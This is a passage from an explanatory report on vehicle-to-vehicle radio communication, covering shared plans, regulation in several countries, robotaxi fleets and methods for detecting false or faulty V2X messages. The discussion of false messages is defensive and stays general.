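Equipped cars can also report the unequipped road users that their sensors detect. This is useful at much lower levels of adoption than exchanging plans is. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden from an approaching equipped car, but five other vehicles have a clear view. The approaching car needs only one of the five to be equipped and have suitable sensors. If p is the share of vehicles that meet both conditions, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 41 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 83 per cent when p is 30 per cent. The chance that any particular one of the five can exchange plans with the approaching car is only 10 or 30 per cent.

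Abdel Madjid and colleagues designed a system of this kind in which cars share forecasts of how other road users will move. Each car keeps a list of the pedestrians, cyclists and human-driven cars around it, and marks which ones it has detected itself and which it knows about only by radio. When a forecast arrives, the car checks whether it refers to a road user already on the list and adjusts the forecast's timing to its own clock. If the car has its own forecast for that road user, it combines the two, accounting for the uncertainty of each. Each car broadcasts only its own original forecasts, never the combined ones, because otherwise it could receive its own mistake back from another car and treat it as independent confirmation.

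Messages must be small for this to work on real radios. The researchers limit them to 1,500 bytes each, sent ten times a second, while systems that exchange processed sensor data have needed 23,000 or even 120,000 bytes per message. A car that reported 30 road users would have 50 bytes for each, about the size of the short intent message that Wang and colleagues tested on the highway.

The gains measured on real recordings were below 2 per cent, as reported earlier. This average includes road users that both cars could see well, so it probably understates the gain for those hidden from one car. Forecasts of what pedestrians will do also remain uncertain, whichever car makes them.

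Roadside sensors improve the odds further, because only the receiving car needs a radio. At a junction with a camera and a transmitter, 10 per cent of cars benefit when 10 per cent are equipped. METRO Magazine reported that Georgia's transport department had connected the traffic signals at more than 1,200 junctions, and planned to equip every signal on its state routes over ten years. A public authority can install roadside equipment without waiting for anyone to buy a new car.

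### What the rules require in 2026

In January 2017 the US regulator NHTSA published a draft safety standard that would have required a radio in all new light vehicles, using the Wi-Fi-based type known in the US as DSRC. The radios would have sent Basic Safety Messages, which report a vehicle's status but not its plans. NHTSA received 492 comments. Most organisations broadly supported the proposal, while most private citizens who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves.

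In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio spectrum, opened 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for road traffic to unlicensed devices such as home Wi-Fi. It chose the cellular type of radio, C-V2X, for the remaining 30. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2023), NHTSA cited the new radio technology and the spectrum decision, and said it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate.

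Even a mandate would have taken years to have much effect. If drivers replaced one-fifteenth of all cars each year, a third of cars would be equipped after five years, and both cars would be equipped in 11 per cent of encounters. After ten years, those figures would be 67 and 44 per cent.

The FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2024) set the technical rules for C-V2X. The FCC's later *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) ends all DSRC operation on 14 December 2026, leaving C-V2X as the only standard on American roads, though few vehicles use it. The guidance describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse" and reports 124 active licensees nationwide.

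Congress has not revived the mandate. ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), which covers the House bills on transport funding and vehicle safety, lists new money for "digital infrastructure", a term that includes communications systems and sensors, but no requirement for V2V radios. The vehicle safety bill would instead require, within three years, automatic emergency braking that responds to cyclists and motorcyclists. This technology uses the car's own sensors, so it protects people who send no messages. A House committee approved the funding bill in May, but it had made no further progress by late July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

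Other American work is still in research and trials. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Research To Support Establishing a National Strategy for Transportation Digital Infrastructure* (2026) was still seeking public input in March. Caltrans' *Maintenance, Operations, and Enhancement of C-V2X Infrastructure Phase IV* (2026) funds the upkeep of a testbed on one California road, El Camino Real, until December 2027.

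Europe has more equipped cars. Volkswagen's "Car2X" radio is standard in the ID.7 and optional in eight other models. *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from the group's software company CARIAD, put the number of cars built with the radio at 2.3 million in December 2025. The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so if all 2.3 million were on its roads with their radios on, they would make up about 0.9 per cent of the total. The driver of one would meet another about once in 109 encounters, and about one in 12,000 encounters between any two cars would involve two equipped cars. The actual share of these cars with the radio on is lower, because Volkswagen requires the main user to switch the system on.

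Roadside equipment makes Volkswagen's Wi-Fi-type radio more useful. Germany's motorway company has fitted the radio to more than 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has transmitters along its whole motorway network. But in *Berlin Technology Demonstrations Highlight Life-Saving Potential of Latest Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything Tech*, 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, expected carmakers to begin mass deployment of the newer 5G radio as early as 2026. Europe may therefore end up with two groups of equipped cars that cannot exchange messages directly.

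China chose the cellular radio early. Its industry ministry reserved 20 megahertz for it in 2018, and in 2024 the government selected 20 cities for pilots that link cars, roadside equipment and cloud computers. The number of cities is a poor guide to how many cars on Chinese roads can exchange messages. India is at an earlier stage. Its government stopped requiring a licence to use the spectrum for V2V and roadside messages in June 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *હવેથી વાહનો એકબીજા સાથે વાતચીત કરી શકશે*.

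### Whether any car on sale broadcasts its plan

None of these deployments appears to include planned trajectories. Volkswagen lists warnings, location data and "other information" among what its cars exchange, and its examples are hazards such as emergency braking, the end of a traffic queue or an approaching fire engine. Its driver assistance software can use another vehicle's message to slow the car for a queue that is still out of sight, but that message describes something that has already happened. Autocar's *How two million Volkswagens 'see' hazards before we do* notes that European companies have been developing the technology for more than 20 years.

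Wang and colleagues had to write their own intent messages for commercially available radios, and they used cars with human drivers. For such cars, they suggest estimating the driver's likely limits from past behaviour in similar situations. A car on cruise control could broadcast its set speed, as the approaching car did in their simulated merge. Either would be better than nothing, but the driver could depart from the estimate or the set speed at any moment without knowing that other cars were relying on it.

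The cars that compute trajectories are mostly robotaxis, and their operators have not announced that they broadcast these trajectories to other companies' vehicles. Carmakers may be starting to connect automated driving with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, the European industry group for V2X, has set up a group on automated driving and published a white paper on using V2X to protect cyclists.

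### A fleet with one owner

A robotaxi company can equip every car it owns without waiting for a law, a standard or a competitor. Within its fleet p equals 1, so any two of its cars that meet can exchange plans. They can do this over the mobile network instead of a direct radio link. This may add a few tenths of a second, which matters little when cars moving at 5 m/s are deciding which should enter a narrow street.

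Sharing plans this way could probably prevent or shorten many standoffs within one fleet. Zhou describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van in San Francisco. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, and a fourth was waiting behind the third. With shared plans and a priority rule, the fleet's software could choose which pair should back up and have the rear car of that pair move first. The van would send no messages, but the cars' sensors could detect that it was stopped. The cars could not tell when its driver would return, so they would need a plan that worked even if the van stayed.

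Some blockages begin long before any car has planned the movement that causes them. In May 2026, a group of Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes a report in which unnamed sources blamed Uber's dispatch system, not Waymo's driving software. Under the companies' partnership, Uber and a contractor managed where the cars went between rides. Trajectories a few seconds long would have reached the other cars only after they had all turned into the street. A dispatcher could have used the cars' destinations several minutes earlier to limit how many it sent there. Equipping every car in a fleet to share trajectories does not help much if another company's software chooses their destinations without using the same information.

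Messages sent only within a fleet also don't help when its cars meet vehicles outside it, as in the Austin standoff between three companies' robotaxis. If one car in 50 on a city's streets belongs to the fleet, 98 per cent of a fleet car's encounters are with vehicles outside the fleet. The fleet's share of traffic is much higher around depots, stations and concert halls, and its messages would be most useful there.

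Nobody outside the companies can work out how much time this would save, because that would require a count of the stops in which one of a fleet's cars was blocking another. In the proceeding on the San Francisco power cut, Waymo first claimed that its data on stopped cars were confidential. It later published the figures for that incident, but continued to claim confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

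## False messages and how they can be detected

Two robotaxis from the same fleet can rely on each other's messages because one company controls both. A car that receives a plan from a vehicle outside its fleet needs another way to judge whether the plan is reliable. The main safeguard in today's radio standards is a digital signature, which authenticates the sender but doesn't establish that the message is true.

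### What a signature establishes

Each car holds a private key and a certificate, issued by a recognised authority, that contains the matching public key. The car uses the private key to sign every message it sends. Receivers check the signature with the public key (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022, *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*). The check fails if somebody has altered the message or the sender has no valid certificate, so a successful check shows that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way.

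A signature does not prove that a message is true. If the owner has tampered with the car, or its positioning system gives the wrong location, the car signs a false position in the same way as a true one. *The Need Of Trustworthy Announcements To Achieve Driving Comfort* (2024) gives the example of an authorised sender who announces an accident that has not happened, which sends other drivers on a detour.

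The European standard, ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), calls any false or misleading transmission "misbehaviour", whether or not the sender intended it. Misbehaviour detection checks whether the content of a correctly signed message is plausible. A car that reports misbehaviour has to include the original signed message as evidence, and the signature prevents the sender from later denying having sent it.

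### Pseudonyms

If a car always signed its messages with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore use short-term certificates, called pseudonyms, and change them regularly. This protects drivers' privacy but also makes it harder to trace a driver who sends false messages.

A car that detects a false message can report it to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which investigates and decides on a response, such as withdrawing the sender's certificate. ETSI requires that this authority be unable to link a car's short-term identity, or pseudonym, to its long-term one. The authority can establish that a pseudonym sent false messages, but may have to query other parts of the certificate system to find out whether two pseudonyms belong to one car.

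Reporting is also slow. A car may store its reports until it reaches a Wi-Fi hotspot, a charging station or a workshop, and it does not wait for the authority's decision. The authority can respond by sending other cars a revocation list so that they stop trusting the reported car's certificate. It can also use a denylist, which only stops the issuing bodies from giving the reported car new certificates, so that car can keep using those it already has. According to ETSI, Europe's certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future version.

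Changing pseudonyms can also disrupt honest cooperation. In its 2024 study of manoeuvre coordination, ETSI warned that a car might change its pseudonym mid-manoeuvre, and suggested letting cars keep the same one for a set period. Otherwise, a car that had agreed to open a gap could appear to vanish and be replaced by an unknown car.

### What false messages do to traffic

False content can harm traffic in four main ways:

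- An invented vehicle can make real ones brake or wait for nothing.
- A false position or speed can lead a following car to misjudge its distance from the sender.
- A plan that the sender does not mean to keep can draw another car into its path, if the plan is to stop, or keep others waiting, if the plan is to go.
- A false fault report can bring nearby traffic to a halt.

An attacker can also cause harm by delaying honest messages, as in the test-track trial described earlier.

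Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of which sent false data. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to messages. The researchers ran the simulation once without false data, once with each of nine kinds, and once with all nine combined. The table gives the main results.

| False content | Collisions | Collisions in which a car was acting on false data |
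|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speeds | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Headings | 75 | 0 |
| Positions | 74 | 1 |
| All nine kinds combined | 66 | 7 |

The other five kinds produced 60 to 66 collisions. Only the result for false speeds is clearly not due to chance. A count of about 66 would vary by roughly plus or minus eight in repeated runs, and false headings added nine collisions even though none of the cars that collided was acting on false data at the time. Gaber and colleagues used a single traffic scenario with fixed random settings, and they caution that a car acting on false data when it crashed did not necessarily crash because of it.

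Gaber and colleagues could trace the whole sequence of one collision. A stationary car reported that it was moving fast, and the car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). The rear car's own sensors would have detected the obstacle, but the simulation left out this protection. The simulator normally keeps a following car to a safe speed, but they switched this check off whenever a car was acting on messages. The 105 collisions therefore show what can happen when cars let false speed messages override their following distance. A car that used messages only to become more cautious would not have accelerated.

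The effects of false data can also spread through honest senders. In another sequence, a false message caused a second car to move off. That car truthfully broadcast its own movement, and a third car moved off in response. Checking the second car's message would have found nothing wrong.

False data about other road users can also cause needless braking. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) found that this happened in three-quarters of their simulated scenarios and that existing cross-checks detected fewer than 13 per cent of the falsifications.

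These studies cover false status messages and false sensor data, as does much of the work on detection. The false positions, false speeds and delays in the benchmark data of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) are all in status messages. Research on closely spaced platoons has begun to include manoeuvres, as in *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025). The harm that false planned trajectories would do in ordinary traffic remains largely unmeasured.

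### Why a false plan is harder to catch

A receiver can check a reported position immediately if the sender is in view. If a car reports that it is 40 m ahead but radar shows it at 25 m, the message is wrong. A planned trajectory describes future positions, so a receiver can check each one only when its time arrives.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 67.5 m from a junction. It broadcasts a plan to keep its speed for two seconds, then brake at 3 m/s² and stop at the line, but it will not brake. For the first two seconds, other cars observe nothing that contradicts the plan. After another 0.8 seconds, the car is 1 m ahead of its planned position, which a careful observer might treat as the first sign that something is wrong. By then it is about 25 m from the junction and will reach it in 1.7 seconds.

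A car waiting to cross might have set off when it received the false plan. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it would need five seconds to travel the 25 m needed to clear the junction, but the other car would arrive after 4.5 seconds. When the false plan was detected after 2.8 seconds, the crossing car would have moved about 8 m and would probably already have been in the other car's path.

Longer plans take longer to check. A 30-second reference trajectory of the kind that ETSI's study proposes could be accurate for ten seconds and false after that. A plan that turns out wrong doesn't prove deception either, because cars that send truthful messages also revise their plans whenever the traffic ahead changes. Casimiro and colleagues see a weakness in every approach. Software that infers intentions from movement can misread an unusual driver, while a system in which cars declare their intentions is vulnerable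 to malicious cars.

### The available checks

ETSI sorts the checks that a receiving car can make into five classes. The car can check a message for implausible values, such as those that exceed physical limits, and for conflicts with the sender's earlier messages, the map, the car's own sensor data, or messages of other types or from other senders.

**Physical limits.** No car can brake at 15 m/s² on ordinary tyres, and a long lorry cannot turn as tightly as a small car. A receiver can reject a plan that requires either, even if it cannot detect the sender. This is the only one of the four kinds of check that tests a whole plan the moment it arrives. However, it accepts every plan that is physically possible for the car, including the false plan to stop at the junction. Strict limits also catch some honest senders. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that a reported speed far above the speed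 limit may be a mistake or a lie, but the sender may also be an ambulance.

A receiver can check a message against its own cameras, radar and lidar, which can show whether the sender exists, where it is and how fast it is moving. This is the best defence against invented vehicles, at least nearby, but it doesn't work for a car the sensors can't see. Rejecting every message that the sensors can't confirm would lose the main benefit of the radio, while accepting every message they can't contradict would mean treating an invented car behind a lorry as real.

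When the receiver can't observe a place, it may be able to check a message against reports from other cars with a clear view. One honest witness would only tie with one dishonest sender, so the receiver needs at least two to outvote it. If five other vehicles have a clear view and 10 per cent of vehicles can report what they detect, the chance that at least two of the five can do so is 8 per cent. If 30 per cent of vehicles can report, the chance is 47 per cent. One sender using several pseudonyms could also pass for several witnesses.

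Other cars can confirm a sender's position but not its intention, since they have no access to its planning software. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest comparing a car's manoeuvre messages with its own status messages. If the car planned to slow down but its reported speed has not changed, the messages conflict. This catches a sender that has falsified only one type of message, but only once the time to slow down has come.

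A receiver could give more weight to senders whose earlier messages proved accurate. *TruPercept* (2019) tested a similar scheme, in which cars score one another's reports of nearby objects. In a simulated sequence, an oncoming car behaved honestly for the first half and then began to report a vehicle that did not exist. Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.15 by the end, while an honest car's stayed at about 0.82. The scheme identified the dishonest car only after it had sent false data. The test also replayed a single moment 100 times, so the evidence was much steadier than it would be on a real road.

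*CATS* (2025) combines a record with majority checks and treats malicious senders and badly calibrated sensors as one problem. It acknowledges that a sender can pass bad data to many vehicles before the network excludes it.

Records of whether cars keep to their plans have further weaknesses. In the motorway simulations described earlier, cars often had to abandon lane changes that both vehicles had agreed on. A record would count many of these as broken plans, so cars in dense traffic would score badly without having lied. A dishonest sender could keep a good score by telling the truth until a lie was useful. Cars also rarely meet the same stranger twice, and a car that changes its pseudonym every five minutes, for example, loses its record each time, whether good or bad.

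False alarms limit all of these methods. Zhang and colleagues' new check caught 58 to 84 per cent of the falsifications at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If such a check tested 1,000 cars, one of them dishonest, it would probably catch that one but also flag about 50 honest ones. A flag might therefore justify keeping a little more distance from a car, but not revoking its certificate.

### The gap in the manoeuvre standards

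Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm examined SAE International's manoeuvre standard J3186 while it was still in preparation. They listed 16 threats and rated each on how easy it would be to repeat, how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to notice. Each threat's overall risk was its majority rating across these three criteria, which was high for eight threats, medium for one and low for seven. The ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who did not test the threats in traffic.

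The high-risk group includes messages that invent vehicles and manoeuvres, so that real cars hold back, and agreements that lead two cars to the same place at the same time. To detect such agreements, the researchers propose a simple check that no two parts of a manoeuvre overlap in space and time. The check works only if the receiver has the whole plan. Two cars that have negotiated separately with the same sender each have only their own agreement, so the check works better when cars broadcast what they have agreed.

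Another high-risk threat is a sender that refuses or ignores every request. The proposed check would look for a car that declines several requests within, for example, five seconds. It would be unreliable in heavy traffic, where cars often refuse for a good reason, such as already cooperating with another vehicle. Most forms of cooperation also give cars the right to refuse, so the check could penalise a car for being cautious.

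The paper's main finding was that the standards specified detection methods for status messages and hazard warnings, but not for manoeuvre messages, the only ones that carried a car's plan. Monteuuis and colleagues assumed that some existing checks, such as those for implausible speeds, could be reused, but argued that manoeuvre messages also needed their own. They wanted certificates to include what a car's sensors and maps can do, so that receivers could better judge its messages.

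SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), published after J3186, set a general format for reports and specific contents for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The January 2026 edition of ETSI's reporting standard has modules for hazard warnings and for both the European and the American status messages, but none for manoeuvre messages. ETSI designed the format so that engineers can add new checks without breaking older equipment.

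In its 2024 study of manoeuvre coordination, ETSI stated that receiving vehicles must be able to detect misbehaviour and report it to the security system and to the cars they are cooperating with. Several of the Qualcomm researchers have also sought a patent on testing manoeuvre messages, published as Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2024), *Misbehavior detection in a vehicle-to-everything (V2X) maneuver coordination message*. The delay in the standard matters little while cars on sale do not broadcast their plans, but it would matter a great deal if they began to do so before the standard was ready.

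### A faulty car looks like a lying one

If the approaching car in the junction example had meant to stop but its brakes had failed, other cars would have observed the same plan to brake, the same two seconds of agreement with the plan, and the same failure to slow down. ETSI's definition of misbehaviour covers both faulty equipment and attackers.

A car about to cross should keep out of the way of another car that departs from its shared trajectory, whatever the reason. The Arizona State design treats "rogue" cars on the same principle. Cars therefore don't need to establish the other car's intent before they respond to a departure that their sensors can detect.

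The conflict arises with fault reports, when the danger is not yet visible. If a car broadcasts a brake failure at once, cross traffic may gain about two seconds of warning, as calculated earlier, but nobody outside the car can verify the report in that time. Other vehicles should respond immediately to a genuine report and ignore a forged one, yet the two messages can be identical.

Some existing checks would count against the genuine report. One of ETSI's example checks flags a car that warns of its own breakdown while its status messages still show it moving. That is reasonable for a warning that means "I have stopped here". But car A on the one-lane street lost power at 5 m/s and rolled for another five seconds. If its software had sent this type of warning as soon as the motor died, receivers running the check would have classed an accurate and useful warning as misbehaviour. A separate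 message meaning "I have a fault and am about to stop" would avoid the problem, though a forger could use it too.

J3186 already lets a vehicle cancel a manoeuvre it has agreed to, and Monteuuis and colleagues mention a flat tyre as a reason. A receiver can't check the tyre by radar in the first second, but it could check whether the car then slows down and leaves the lane, as a car with a flat tyre would. A sender that repeatedly cancels manoeuvres, reports flat tyres as the reason and never slows down is either dishonest or has a broken sensor.

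A false claim can also block a road. Under Casimiro and colleagues' protocol, if the car with priority on the one-lane street reports a false position, the other car may keep waiting even though the street is empty. Casimiro and colleagues note that the waiting car could use lidar or cameras instead of relying on the message, which would solve the problem wherever the whole street is visible.

### The cost of each mistake

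Whether to act on an unverified fault report depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let q be the probability that the report is genuine, F the cost of responding to it and C the cost of ignoring a genuine one. If the response prevents the harm, a car should respond when F is less than q × C, that is, when

q > F/C.

Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a genuine report leads to a crash one time in ten, and that an abrupt stop leads to an equally serious crash one time in 500. A car should then stop abruptly if the chance that the report is genuine is above 2 per cent. If most senders were honest, very few reports would fall below that threshold, which is why it seems reasonable to argue that a false alarm need cause nothing worse than a stop.

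A car that brakes hard in response to a false message can cause a crash. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m apart, and the human driver of the rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The rear car has 50 m to stop but needs 63 m, so it hits the front car at about 46 km/h. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below about 18 m.

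The harm a false alarm does therefore depends mainly on how sharply cars respond to it. If an abrupt stop caused a crash one time in 50 instead of one in 500, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 20 per cent. If cars respond gently, the threshold is close to zero. A car waiting at the stop line can respond to a report of failed brakes by waiting a few more seconds, which is worth doing even if the report is almost certainly false. A car 30 m from the junction and travelling at 15 m/s can stop by braking at just under 4 m/s². A car already in the junction should usually drive on and clear it.

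This suggests a response in two steps. When a report is unconfirmed, a car takes precautions that would do little harm if the report were false, and it saves its hardest braking for a danger that its own sensors detect or other evidence supports. This gives up some protection when the report is true. In the motorway example, if the car ahead really is about to stop dead, braking at 3 m/s² for the first second wastes part of the warning. The loss is limited, because the car has already begun to slow and its sensors soon show whether the car ahead is doing the same.

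A forger can also change q by sending more reports. If a busy area produces one genuine fault report a day and someone forges 200, the chance that a given report is genuine falls to about 0.5 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold in the example. Receivers that followed the rule strictly would then ignore the genuine report too, while cars that kept responding would stop unnecessarily 200 times a day. At an intersection run by reservations, where an undetected breakdown can cause a pile-up, the manager could close the intersection on any report and reopen it as soon as its cameras showed no stopped car. With five cars arriving every second, a five-second check would delay about 25 cars, though a forger could cause this delay repeatedly.

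Removing the forger quickly would solve this, but pseudonyms and delayed reporting slow the removal. ETSI's standard specifies how cars report misbehaviour but not how they should respond on the road, so each manufacturer has to choose its own threshold for responding. Two cars that receive the same fault report may react differently, one braking and the other driving on, which makes both harder for the traffic behind to predict.

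After the event, it matters less whether a false message was deliberate. A car whose broken sensor repeatedly reports failed brakes causes as much trouble as one that forges messages, and the authority could reasonably suspend its certificate until somebody repairs it. ETSI expects cars to check their own outgoing messages, which should catch some of these faults first. But the authority should not suspend a car's certificate over one fault report that nobody could confirm. That would give manufacturers a reason to make their cars wait until they were certain of a fault before reporting it, and a warning of failed brakes that arrives two seconds late is of very little use.
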